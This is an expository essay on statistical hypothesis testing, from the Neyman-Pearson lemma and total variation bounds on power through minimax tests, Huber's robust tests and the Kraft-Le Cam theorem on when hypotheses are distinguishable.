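# Minimax tests and the limits of detecting a distribution close to the null

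## Tests, errors and the distance between two distributions

A statistical test is a rule for using data to decide whether to keep or reject a default assumption about the distribution the data came from. This assumption is the *null*, and it can specify one distribution or a set of them. The *alternative* is whatever the test should detect. A medical researcher's null might be that a pill has no effect, and a factory inspector's might be that a machine still makes bolts of the usual width. For a machine-learning model in use, the null can be that today's inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Engineers call a test of that null an out-of-distribution detector.

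Part of the theory of testing is about building good tests, including minimax tests, which have the best possible worst-case performance. The rest is about the limits of testing. No test does much better than guessing if the alternative lies too close to the null for the amount of data, or if nobody can specify the alternative well enough. Both parts start from the case of a single null distribution and a single alternative distribution. Statisticians call a hypothesis *simple* if it contains one distribution and *composite* if it contains several. With two simple hypotheses, the best test and the limit on its performance both have explicit forms.

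### Two ways to be wrong

A test decides, for every possible data set, whether to reject the null or keep it. It can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is rejecting the null when it is true, and a miss, which is keeping the null when the alternative is true. The *level* of a test is the largest probability that it rejects when the null is true. Its *power* against a given alternative is the probability that it rejects when that alternative is true, which is one minus the miss probability.

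This way of setting up the problem comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's 1933 paper, *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They doubted that probability theory could show whether any particular hypothesis was true, and looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not lead people wrong too often in the long run. They left the investigator to decide how to weigh the two errors against each other. They compared this choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict. The answer depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals, and mathematics can only show how to control the risks. In their procedure, they fixed the level first and then made misses as rare as possible.

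A low level does not by itself make a test useful. A test that ignores the data and rejects the null at random with probability 0.05 has level 0.05, but its power against every alternative is also 0.05. A test at that level is better than guessing only if its power exceeds 0.05.

Tests that do use the data can still differ in quality at the same level. Neyman and Pearson took five observations from a normal distribution with a known mean and asked whether its standard deviation had doubled, with a false-alarm probability of 0.01. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which measures spread around the sample's own mean, misses the change with probability 0.49. Measuring spread around the known mean reduces that to 0.42 with the same false-alarm probability and the same number of observations. It would be useful to know when no further improvement is possible.

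### Why the likelihood ratio test is best

Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability (or density) of the data set $x$ under the null and $p_1(x)$ its probability under the alternative. The *likelihood ratio* $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ is how many times as probable the data are under the alternative as under the null. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at a given level rejects the null when this ratio exceeds a threshold $k$, chosen so that the false-alarm probability equals that level.

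Lehmann and Romano, in the standard graduate textbook *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, explain the lemma as a shopping problem. The price of putting a data set in the rejection group is its probability under the null, its value is its probability under the alternative, and the budget is the level. A shopper gets the most value from a limited budget by buying the goods with the highest value per dollar first.

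One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. The data are a single whole number from 1 to 10. Under the null, all ten numbers are equally likely, and under the alternative, the number $j$ has probability $j/55$. The likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null increases with $j$, so the best test rejects the null for the largest numbers. At level 0.1 it rejects only on a 10, and its power is 10/55, or about 0.18. At level 0.2 it rejects on a 9 or a 10, with power 19/55, or about 0.35. To have a level of exactly 0.05, the test must reject on a 10 only if a fair coin lands heads, which gives it a power of about 0.09.

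The proof takes a few lines. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the probability with which the likelihood ratio test rejects on data $x$, and let $\varphi^*(x)$ be the same for a rival whose level is no higher. Where $p_1(x) > k\,p_0(x)$, the likelihood ratio test always rejects, so $\varphi(x) - \varphi^*(x)$ cannot be negative. Where $p_1(x) < k\,p_0(x)$ it never rejects, so the difference cannot be positive. Either way

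$$[\varphi(x) - \varphi^*(x)]\,[p_1(x) - k\,p_0(x)] \ge 0 .$$

Adding this up over all $x$ gives

$$\text{power}(\varphi) - \text{power}(\varphi^*) \;\ge\; k\,[\text{level}(\varphi) - \text{level}(\varphi^*)] \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Lehmann and Romano add the corollary that the power of the best test is strictly greater than its level unless the two distributions are identical. Any difference between them therefore gives some advantage over guessing, but the advantage may be tiny, and its size depends on how far apart the distributions are.

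### Total variation distance

The measure of distance that fits this question is *total variation distance*, or TV: the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \max_A |P_1(A) - P_0(A)| = \tfrac12 \int |p_1 - p_0| .$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data. (Conventions vary. Lehmann and Romano use the name for the integral without the ½, so their version runs from 0 to 2.)

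Take any test and let $A$ be the collection of data sets on which it rejects. Its false-alarm probability is $P_0(A)$ and its miss probability is $1 - P_1(A)$. Therefore

$$\text{false alarm} + \text{miss} = 1 - [P_1(A) - P_0(A)] \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}.$$

Equality holds when $A$ contains exactly the data sets that are more probable under the alternative than under the null, since each of these raises $P_1(A) - P_0(A)$ and any other would lower it or leave it unchanged. That is the likelihood ratio test with threshold 1. A test that sometimes tosses a coin is an average of tests that do not, so it cannot beat the bound either. Rearranging the inequality gives the form that matters most in practice:

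$$\text{power} \le \text{level} + \mathrm{TV}.$$

Rejecting at random, without using the data, gives power equal to the level, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is the most power that any test can gain over guessing. This bound does not depend on the test, so more computing or a better statistic can help a test reach it but not exceed it.

In the ten-number example, the data sets to reject are 6 to 10. Their total probability is 40/55 under the alternative and 1/2 under the null, so TV is about 0.23. At level 0.5 the best test has power 0.73, which equals the ceiling. At level 0.1 the best test has power of only 0.18, below the ceiling of 0.33.

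How close a test with a small level can come to the power ceiling of level plus TV depends on the shapes of the two distributions. The MIT lecture notes *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024* use a pair for which the ceiling can be reached, uniform distributions on the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 0 to 2, with a TV of 0.5. Rejecting above 1 gives level 0 and power 0.5, and lowering the cutoff to 0.9 gives level 0.05 and power 0.55. In both cases, the power equals level plus TV.

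*Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with $f$-Divergences* (2025) describes the region formed by all achievable pairs of false-alarm and miss probabilities. Likelihood ratio tests trace its lower edge, and TV determines only the smallest sum of the two probabilities along that edge. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of proofs that rely on TV, because they cannot separate the role of the level from the role of the miss probability. A low TV therefore rules out a good test, but when the false-alarm rate has to be very small, a high TV only suggests that one exists.

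### A shifted normal mean

Suppose there are $n$ independent observations from a normal distribution with variance 1. The null is that the mean is 0, and the alternative is that it equals some known positive number $\delta$. Writing $\bar{x}$ for the sample mean, the likelihood ratio of the whole sample works out to

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \exp\!\left(n\delta\,\bar{x} - \tfrac12 n\delta^2\right),$$

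which rises with $\bar{x}$. So the best test rejects when the sample mean is large enough. For level 0.05 the cutoff is $1.645/\sqrt{n}$, the value that Neyman and Pearson derived in their first worked example. Under the alternative, $\sqrt{n}\,\bar{x}$ has a normal distribution with mean $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$ and variance 1, and the power is

$$\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\delta - 1.645),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

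The TV between the two possible distributions of the sample is also easy to find, because $\bar{x}$ contains all the relevant information. Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, uses the formula $2\Phi(d/2) - 1$ for the TV between two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by $d$. Here $d = \sqrt{n}\,\delta$.

| Observations $n$ | Shift $\delta$ | TV | Ceiling (0.05 + TV) | Power of best test |
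|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1,080 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 108,000 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With 100 observations and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the best possible test misses the shift about three times in four. If the shift is a hundredth of a standard deviation, the test's power is 0.06, compared with 0.05 for a test that ignores the data. Power depends only on $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $\delta$ is the shift in standard deviations, so a shift ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many observations for the same power. Power of 0.95 takes about 1,080 observations for the larger shift and about 108,000 for the smaller one.

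The ceiling is loose in the first three rows and tight in the last two. With 1,080 observations, the level-0.05 cutoff falls halfway between the two means, where the likelihood ratio equals 1 and the sum of the errors is smallest. The gap widens again at stricter levels. With 100 observations, a shift of 0.1 and a level of 0.001, the ceiling is still 0.38 but the best test's power is 0.02.

Even a commonly recommended experiment can have little power when the truth is close to the null. Neyman (1957), in *The Use of the Concept of Power in Agricultural Experimentation*, tabulated the power of experiments that count how often a treatment succeeds, where the null is a success rate of at most one half. One design that advisers often recommended used 15 trials and a level of about 0.01. It detects a true success rate of 0.7 with probability 0.297, and a rate of 0.6 with probability 0.09. Even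 with 40 trials and a level of about 0.05, the test misses a rate of 0.6 about two times in three. Neyman thought that experimenters who saw such figures would abandon many of their current experiments to enlarge the more important ones.

### No evidence of a departure, and evidence of no departure

When a test has low power, keeping the null is only weak evidence against the alternative. In the example with 100 observations, the test keeps the null with probability 0.95 if the mean is 0 and with probability 0.74 if the mean is 0.1. Someone who starts with even odds between the two means and learns only that the test kept the null should assign a probability of 56% to a mean of 0. With 1,080 observations that probability would be 95%, so only the larger sample gives good evidence against a mean of 0.1.

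Neyman stated explicitly that acting as if the null were established is justified, in the same sense as a rejection, only if the test had a high probability of detecting an appreciable error in the null, "say .95 or greater". Mayo (2014), in *Neyman, Power, and Severity*, found the same standard in a 1955 paper in which Neyman answered the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had proposed measuring how far data confirm a hypothesis. Mayo also proposes a refinement, because power treats every "keep" as if the data had only just fallen short of the cutoff, and the data are often more informative than that. In the 100-observation example, sample means of 0.1 and −0.1 both lead to "keep". If the true mean were 0.1, a result above 0.1 would occur half the time and a result above −0.1 about 98% of the time. So a sample mean of −0.1 is strong evidence against a shift as large as 0.1, even though the test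 had power of only 0.26 against it.

Researchers have often ignored the distinction. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding (bleeding from swollen veins) that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported calculation had given a required sample of 1,800. If the difference that the investigators considered worthwhile was real, the trial had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result, the same as a test that ignores the data and rejects at random at the conventional 0.05 level. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* covers ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021, and estimates that 81% of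 the articles that discussed a nonsignificant result may have taken it to mean no effect.

To get positive evidence of no departure, someone has to name the size of departure that would matter. Hait describes a simple procedure that computes a confidence interval and declares the effect negligible only if the whole interval lies within the negligible range. With 100 observations, a 95% interval for the mean extends 0.196 on either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit within a negligible range of −0.1 to 0.1, whatever the data. The procedure needs at least 385 observations to have any chance of succeeding. With 1,080, it succeeds about 82% of the time if the true mean is exactly 0. No sample size will establish that the mean *is* exactly 0, because for any $n$ there are shifts so small that the power against them barely exceeds the level.

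A shift in a normal mean is too small to detect reliably when it is much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$. For other distributions, the TV between two whole samples is often hard to calculate, so statisticians usually work with Hellinger distance, which changes in a simple way as independent observations accumulate.

In the normal example, the same cutoff is best for every positive $\delta$, so choosing the test requires knowing the sign of $\delta$ but not its value. With 100 observations, the test that rejects for large sample means has power 0.004 against a shift of −0.1, far worse than guessing. Neyman and Pearson noted that no single test is best once both signs are possible. The usual compromise splits the false-alarm probability between the two tails, and its power against a shift of 0.1 in either direction is 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the one-sided test when the sign is known. Much more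 is unknown when the alternative could be any of a large set of distributions, and there is no longer a single likelihood ratio to compute.

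## 1939 to 1973: tests that are best in the worst case

With one null distribution and one alternative, the likelihood ratio test is best at every level. When the alternative is a set of distributions, a test that is strong against one member may be weak against another. In the normal example, the test that rejects for large sample means is best against positive shifts but worse than guessing against negative ones, and the reverse is true of the test that rejects for small sample means. Neither is better overall, so choosing between them requires a rule for comparing tests across the whole set.

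In 1939, the statistician Abraham Wald treated testing and estimation as special cases of a general decision problem, in which each wrong decision carries a loss. The *risk* of a procedure is its average loss under a given distribution, and Wald proposed choosing the procedure whose largest risk is as small as possible. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he also interpreted the problem as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the procedure, the other picks the distribution, and the second player wins whatever the first one loses.

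### Worst-case risk

For a test $\varphi$, the *worst-case risk* is the largest false-alarm probability over the null plus the largest miss probability over the alternative:

$$R(\varphi) = \sup_{P \in \text{null}} P(\varphi \text{ rejects}) + \sup_{Q \in \text{alternative}} Q(\varphi \text{ keeps}).$$

A test that ignores the data and rejects with a fixed probability has a worst-case risk of 1, so a test beats guessing only if its worst-case risk is below 1. A *minimax test* has the smallest worst-case risk of all tests. Erich Lehmann, who developed much of this theory, instead fixed the level, as Neyman and Pearson had done, and looked for the test with the largest minimum power over the alternative, which he called *maximin*. Both kinds of test apply the same idea with a different trade-off between the two errors, and both are called minimax.

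Either way, there has to be a gap between the null and the alternative. If the alternative includes distributions arbitrarily close to the null, and power varies continuously with the distribution, the minimum power of any test is at most its level. Lehmann and Romano therefore exclude from the alternative an *indifference zone* of departures too small for a miss to be a serious error. In the normal example, the null could be a mean of 0 and the alternative any mean at least 0.1 away from 0.

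### Lehmann's method

Finding a minimax test directly would mean comparing all possible tests, each at its own worst distribution. Lehmann's method, which he published in 1950, reduces the problem to one that the Neyman-Pearson lemma can solve:

1. Choose a prior, meaning a set of probability weights, over the distributions in the null, and another over those in the alternative.
2. Form the two mixtures. A mixture is the distribution that results from drawing one member of a set at random, according to the weights, and then sampling from it.
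3. Take the most powerful test, at the desired level $\alpha$, of the null mixture against the alternative mixture. Let $\beta$ be its power against the alternative mixture.
4. Check that this test has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$ under *every* distribution in the null, and power of at least $\beta$ against *every* distribution in the alternative.

By construction, the test has these error probabilities on average over the two priors. If its worst-case error probabilities are no higher than these averages, it is minimax.

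To see why, take any rival test with level $\alpha$. Its false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$ under every null, so it is also at most $\alpha$ under the mixture of nulls. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the rival's power against the alternative mixture is then at most $\beta$. That power is an average over the alternatives, and a minimum cannot exceed an average, so

$$\text{rival's minimum power} \;\le\; \text{rival's average power} \;\le\; \beta \;\le\; \text{minimum power of Lehmann's test}.$$

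The same argument shows that no other choice of priors makes the problem harder. Lehmann's test has level at most $\alpha$ and power at least $\beta$ for any other pair of mixtures, so the best level-$\alpha$ test for that pair also has power at least $\beta$. Statisticians call the two mixtures that pass the check a *least favourable pair*.

The normal example with 100 observations shows both a failure and a success. Suppose the prior puts all its weight on a mean of 0.1. The most powerful test is then one-sided, with $\beta = 0.26$, and it fails the check because its power against −0.1 is 0.004. With equal weights on 0.1 and −0.1, the likelihood ratio of the mixture to the null is

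$$\tfrac12 e^{-n\delta^2/2}\left(e^{n\delta\bar{x}} + e^{-n\delta\bar{x}}\right), \qquad \delta = 0.1,$$

which grows as $\bar{x}$ moves away from 0 in either direction. The best test is therefore the usual two-sided one. It has power 0.17 against both 0.1 and −0.1 and more against larger shifts, so it passes. What looked like a compromise is in fact the test with the highest guaranteed power. A guarantee of 0.95 would take about 1,300 observations, compared with 1,080 when the sign of the shift is known.

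### When a least favourable pair exists

With this method, the priors have to be guessed, and a least favourable pair may not exist. For a composite null and a single alternative distribution, Lehmann and Romano give conditions under which a least favourable prior exists. The observations and the parameters that label the null distributions must be lists of real numbers. The set of parameters must be closed (it contains its own boundary), and the densities must vary continuously with the parameters. Finally, the probability of any bounded set of data must go to zero as the parameters go to infinity. Without this last condition, the nulls could keep getting harder to tell from the alternative as the parameters go to infinity, with no hardest one.

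Lehmann mistakenly left out the requirement of a closed set in a 1952 paper, as the textbook points out. The requirement matters, for example, when the null contains all normal distributions with variance 1 and mean strictly below 0, and the alternative has mean 1. The hardest null distribution to distinguish from the alternative would be the one with mean 0, which is not in the set. A most powerful test still exists, but no prior on the null produces it.

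Under the same conditions, some test has power above its level unless the alternative is a mixture of nulls. Kraft, crediting Le Cam, extended this criterion to sets of alternatives in 1955. The alternative can be such a mixture even in ordinary problems. Suppose there is one observation, the null contains every normal distribution with variance 1, and the alternative is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. If the null's mean is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, the observation has exactly the alternative distribution, so no test of this null can have power above its level against this alternative.

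### Symmetric problems and the Hunt-Stein theorem

Symmetry often helps in guessing a least favourable pair of priors. Priors that favour one of several interchangeable distributions give the statistician a clue, so least favourable priors should normally treat those distributions alike. In one of Lehmann and Romano's examples, an experiment on matched pairs records whether the treated member of each pair did better. Suppose there are ten pairs. Under the null, the probability that the treated member does better is at most 1/2 in every pair. Under the alternative, it is at least 1/2 in every pair and at least 0.9 in one or more of them.

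In the hardest alternatives, the treated member does better with probability 0.9 in one pair and 1/2 in the other nine. There are ten such alternatives, and by symmetry each gets the same weight. The likelihood ratio of the resulting mixture depends only on the number of pairs in which the treated member did better. Rejecting when that number is 8 or more gives a level of 0.055. The guaranteed power is only 0.083, and no test with the same level has a higher guaranteed power.

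In a 1946 paper that they never published, Gilbert Hunt and Charles Stein used symmetry to avoid searching for priors. If we apply any test for the ten pairs to the data in every possible order and average the resulting probabilities of rejection, we get a test that ignores the order. Its probability of rejecting under a given distribution is an average of the original test's probabilities under reordered versions of that distribution, all of which belong to the same hypothesis. Averaging therefore cannot raise the level or lower the minimum power, so a test that is best among those that ignore the order is minimax among all tests.

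Some symmetries, such as adding the same constant to every observation, give infinitely many versions to average over, with no uniform distribution on them. The *Hunt-Stein theorem* requires only a sequence of distributions that get closer and closer to uniform. For shifts, uniform distributions on the intervals from $-n$ to $n$ work, because moving one by a fixed amount changes it by an amount that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem shows that the standard F-test used in regression and analysis of variance is minimax against all departures of at least a given size, measured relative to the noise.

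The theorem fails for some symmetries, as Stein showed with two independent normal vectors. Both have mean zero and unknown covariance matrices, the second matrix being $\Delta$ times the first. The problem is to decide whether $\Delta$ is small or large, and it is unchanged if the same invertible linear transformation is applied to both vectors. In two or more dimensions, such a transformation can turn almost any pair of observed vectors into almost any other, so a test whose result is unchanged by all these transformations cannot depend on the data. At level 0.05 its power is 0.05. A test that compares only the first coordinates of the two vectors does not have this symmetry, but its power is 0.42 if $\Delta$ is 100 times its largest value under the null.

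Cases the theorem does not cover can be very difficult. Hotelling's T² test, the standard test of whether a multivariate normal mean is zero, is best among the tests that respect the symmetry of its problem. In the 1959 edition of the textbook, Lehmann listed as open the question of whether it is also minimax. Giri, Kiefer and Stein proved in 1963 that it is minimax in two dimensions with three observations. A proof for four observations followed in 1968, and Salaevskii proved the result for all larger samples in 1971, again in two dimensions.

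### A bounded observation with an unknown mean

In these examples, a few numbers describe each distribution. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) solves a problem with far less structure. The data are a single observation $x$ between 0 and 1. The null contains every distribution on that interval with mean at most $m_1$, and the alternative contains every one with mean at least $m_2$, where $m_2 > m_1$.

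The minimax test rejects with probability $x$. An observation of 0.7, for instance, leads to rejection with probability 0.7. Under any distribution, the overall probability of rejecting is the average of $x$, which is the mean. The false-alarm probability is therefore at most $m_1$ and the miss probability at most $1 - m_2$, so the worst-case risk is

$$m_1 + (1 - m_2) = 1 - (m_2 - m_1).$$

To show that no test does better, it is enough to find one null and one alternative that are this hard to tell apart. Two Bernoulli distributions, which produce only the values 0 and 1, are such a pair. Let the probability of a 1 be $m_1$ under the null and $m_2$ under the alternative. The total variation distance between them is $m_2 - m_1$, and the two error probabilities of any test sum to at least one minus this distance. This lower bound equals the risk of the proposed test, so the test is minimax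 and the two Bernoulli distributions are a least favourable pair.

A more obvious test, which rejects whenever $x$ exceeds 0.4, does much worse when $m_1 = 0.3$ and $m_2 = 0.5$. A null distribution with mean 0.3 can put nearly three quarters of its probability just above 0.4 and the rest at 0. An alternative with mean 0.5 can put five sixths at exactly 0.4 and the rest at 1. The test's worst-case risk is therefore 1.58, far worse than guessing, while the minimax test has a risk of 0.8.

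### Huber's robust tests

The likelihood ratio test is best if the two distributions are exactly right, but small errors in them can ruin it. Suppose the null and the alternative are normal with variance 1, and their means are 0 and 1. If the observations are independent, the likelihood ratio of the sample is the product of their individual ratios. A single reading of 10, perhaps from a faulty instrument, multiplies the sample's ratio by about 13,000. About 19 typical observations from the null would be needed to cancel that.

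Peter Huber solved this problem in 1965 by replacing each distribution with a neighbourhood. In one version, a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the data comes from the stated distribution and a fraction $\varepsilon$ from any distribution at all:

$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon G, \qquad G \text{ arbitrary}.$$

The null is the neighbourhood of $P_0$ and the alternative is the neighbourhood of $P_1$. When both have the same $\varepsilon$, the minimax test still multiplies likelihood ratios, but it censors them, counting any ratio below a lower limit $a$ as $a$ and any ratio above an upper limit $b$ as $b$. For the two normal distributions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limits are about 0.39 and 2.6. The reading of 10 then multiplies the evidence by 2.6, the same as a reading of 1.5.

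The limits come from the least favourable pair of distributions, one from each neighbourhood. Under the null, the most damaging contamination falls where the data look like the alternative, and it adds just enough probability there to lower the ratio to $b$. Under the alternative, it falls where the data look like the null and raises the ratio to the lower limit. Lehmann and Romano prove that large values of the censored ratio are most likely under the first of these distributions, among all those in the null neighbourhood, and least likely under the second, among all those in the alternative neighbourhood. A test that rejects for large values therefore performs worst at these two distributions. The same argument holds for any number of independent observations.

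As $\varepsilon$ grows, the two limits approach each other and each observation carries less information. In the normal example, the limits meet at about $\varepsilon = 0.28$. From that value on, the two neighbourhoods share a distribution, so no test has a worst-case risk below 1, whatever the sample size.

Huber and Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how far this approach extends. For each event $A$, let $v(A)$ be the largest probability that any distribution in a hypothesis gives to it. Their main condition, known as *two-alternating*, is that

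$$v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B) \le v(A) + v(B)$$

for all events $A$ and $B$. If both hypotheses satisfy it, along with some technical conditions, a least favourable pair exists and the likelihood ratio test between its two members is minimax. Neighbourhoods in total variation distance satisfy the condition. As Larsson and colleagues point out, it is sufficient for a useful test to exist but not necessary.

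For other neighbourhoods, there may be no pair that is least favourable at every sample size. This happens when Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of how much two distributions differ, defines the neighbourhood. A large-sample version of the problem can still have a solution, which is the pair for which the best test's error probabilities shrink most slowly as observations accumulate. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, proves that whenever a robust minimax test exists for finite samples, its least favourable pair also solves the large-sample problem. If that problem has only one solution, that solution is the only possible candidate, so Lehmann's method no longer requires a guess. Gül uses this to derive tests for total variation neighbourhoods of unequal sizes, whereas Huber's solution assumed equal sizes.

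### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A minimax test can give up a lot of power to guard against alternatives that nobody expects. In the bounded-mean example, suppose every observation is exactly 0.3 under the null and exactly 0.5 under the alternative. The test that rejects above 0.4 never makes a mistake, while the minimax test's error probabilities still add up to 0.8. Lehmann and Romano say that the minimax principle may be "quite unreasonable", for example when another procedure has a slightly larger maximum risk but a much smaller risk almost everywhere else. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, went further and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices". He wanted statistics to rest on personal probabilities.

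Someone who has such probabilities can maximise average power instead. The best test is then the likelihood ratio test against the mixture of alternatives, and for a simple null there is nothing further to check. Wald had already derived tests with the best average power over families of alternatives in 1943. In the normal example with 100 observations, if a shift of 0.1 is nine times as probable as a shift of −0.1, the best test at level 0.05 has an average power of 0.23, compared with 0.17 for the two-sided test. If the shift is negative, however, its power is only 0.006. A *restricted Bayes* procedure limits this danger by minimising the average risk among procedures whose risk stays below a ceiling, set somewhat above the minimax value.

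The objection also affects how to interpret an impossibility result. A high minimax risk means that every test does badly on average under the least favourable priors. Someone with good reason to think those priors implausible may still have a useful test, but its performance depends on that judgement being right.

In 1942, Wald defined *most stringent* tests, which need neither a prior nor an indifference zone. A test's shortfall against an alternative is the difference between its power and the highest power that any test of the same level could achieve against that alternative. Among tests of a given level, the most stringent has the smallest maximum shortfall. Low power therefore doesn't count against a test when the alternative is hard for every test to detect.

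In the normal example, the two-sided test is most stringent as well as minimax. Its power is never more than 0.125 below that of the best test for a known shift, whereas the one-sided test falls short by almost 1 when the shift is large and in the other direction. For the ten matched pairs, the minimax test is again most stringent. Its guaranteed power of 0.083 is far from typical. If the treatment works with probability 0.9 in all ten pairs, the test's power is 0.93. But a most stringent test is usually hard to find when the problem has no symmetry to exploit.

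## 1955 to 1958: hypotheses that no test can tell apart

Even the minimax test can have a worst-case risk of 1, which is no better than guessing. In Huber's problem, this happens when the two neighbourhoods are wide enough to share a distribution. In the mid-1950s, statisticians showed that it can also happen when the null and the alternative have no distribution in common. One of their examples was testing whether a mean is zero.

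### The Kraft-Le Cam theorem

In 1955, Charles Kraft published a general condition for a useful test to exist, crediting it to Lucien Le Cam. The condition concerns mixtures. The *convex hull* of a set of distributions, written co, contains its members and every finite mixture of them. The TV distance between two sets is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the distances between a member of one and a member of the other.

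The theorem covers sets with a *common dominating measure*. This is a single reference measure, such as length on the real line, relative to which every distribution in both sets has a density. For such sets and any $\varepsilon \ge 0$,

$$\text{some test has minimum power} > \text{level} + \varepsilon \iff \mathrm{TV}\big(\mathrm{co}(\text{null}),\, \mathrm{co}(\text{alternative})\big) > \varepsilon .$$

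Equivalently, the smallest worst-case risk is one minus the distance between the convex hulls.

One direction is easy to prove. Take any test, any mixture $\mu$ of nulls and any mixture $\nu$ of alternatives. By the averaging argument from Lehmann's method, the probability of rejecting is at most the level under $\mu$ and at least the minimum power under $\nu$. Therefore

$$\text{minimum power} - \text{level} \;\le\; \nu(\text{reject}) - \mu(\text{reject}) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu).$$

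This holds for every pair of mixtures, so a test's minimum power can exceed its level by at most the distance between the convex hulls. The argument works without a dominating measure.

For the other direction, Kraft used the fact that a flat surface can separate two convex sets that are some distance apart. In a space of distributions, such a surface consists of the distributions under which some function of the data has a particular average. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, that function is a test whose value is the probability of rejecting.

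Any least favourable pair is a closest pair of mixtures, but Larsson and colleagues give a simple problem with no closest pair. The alternative always produces 0. The null contains, for each whole number $n \ge 2$, a distribution that produces 0 with probability $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1n$ and $n$ otherwise. As $n$ grows, the distance from the alternative to these distributions falls towards 0.5 without reaching it. The best test still exists. It rejects when the observation is 0, and has level 0.5 and power 1.

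### Waves that average out

Suppose the data are one observation between 0 and 1 and the null is the uniform distribution. The alternative contains two wave-shaped densities,

$$1 + \pi\varepsilon\sin(2\pi x) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \pi\varepsilon\sin(2\pi x), \qquad 0 < \varepsilon \le 1/\pi .$$

Each wave is at TV distance $\varepsilon$ from the uniform density, so if the statistician knew which one to look for, the best test would have a worst-case risk of $1-\varepsilon$. But the peaks of one wave fill the troughs of the other, so their equal mixture is exactly uniform. By the easy half of the theorem, no test based on one observation has a worst-case risk below 1.

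With two observations, the mixture is no longer uniform, because both observations come from the same wave and tend to fall in the half of the interval where that wave peaks. For the largest waves, with $\varepsilon = 1/\pi \approx 0.32$, a test that rejects when the two observations fall in the same half has level 0.50 and power 0.70 against either wave.

More data does not help if the waves can be arbitrarily narrow. Ermakov (2014), in *On Consistent Hypothesis Testing*, considers the alternative containing every density $1 + \sin(2\pi kx)$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, all at total variation distance 0.32 from uniform. As $k$ grows, the probability of any fixed event approaches its probability under the uniform distribution, because the event contains peaks and troughs in nearly equal proportion. For example, the wave with ten periods gives each of ten equal bins probability 1/10, so a test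 that counts observations in those bins has power equal to its level against that wave. The same argument applies to samples of any size, so the minimum power of every test is at most its level. Later theory made useful tests possible by imposing smoothness conditions that exclude such rapid waves.

### Power against every alternative, with no guaranteed minimum

A test with a worst-case risk of 1 can still be useful against particular alternatives. In *Consistency and Unbiasedness of Certain Nonparametric Tests* (1951, reprinted 2012), Lehmann constructed a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, assuming only that the distributions are continuous. Its power is above its level at every alternative in a very large class.

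Lehmann's test takes two observations from each sample and checks whether both from the first are smaller than both from the second, or both larger. If the distributions are the same, all orderings are equally likely and the probability of this is 1/3. In general it is

$$\frac13 + 2\int (F-G)^2 \, d\,\frac{F+G}{2},$$

where $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ are the probabilities of an observation at or below $x$ under the two distributions. The integral is positive whenever the distributions differ. Repeating the check on separate groups of four observations and rejecting when it succeeds too often gives a test whose power always exceeds its level.

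But the excess can be arbitrarily small. If the first distribution is uniform and the second is one of Ermakov's waves with $k$ periods, the probability of success is $\tfrac13 + 0.076/k^2$. With 1,000 groups of four and a level of 0.05, the power is above 0.99 against the wave with one period but only about 0.055 against the wave with ten, although both are at the same TV distance from the uniform density. As $k$ grows, the excess tends to zero and the power falls towards 0.05.

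Lehmann called such tests *strictly unbiased*. Larsson and colleagues use the same term for the stronger property in Kraft's theorem, that the minimum power over all alternatives exceeds the level.

### Distinguishable sets

In 1958, Wassily Hoeffding and Jacob Wolfowitz studied when two sets of distributions are *distinguishable*. For independent observations from the same distribution, the sets are distinguishable if some test, at some sample size, has a worst-case risk below 1. As Ermakov recounts, they showed that there are then tests whose two error probabilities both approach zero, uniformly over the two sets, as the sample size grows.

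This is because one can divide a large sample into $N$ separate blocks and apply the weak test to each. If the weak test has level $a$ and minimum power $b > a$, the combined test rejects when the weak test rejects in more than a proportion $(a+b)/2$ of the blocks. Each of the two error probabilities is then at most $e^{-N(b-a)^2/2}$. For the two waves with $\varepsilon = 1/\pi$, a pair of observations gives $b - a = 0.20$, and 146 pairs bring both error probabilities below 0.05. So with independent and identically distributed data, either no sample size permits a useful worst-case test or a large enough sample permits an almost perfect one.

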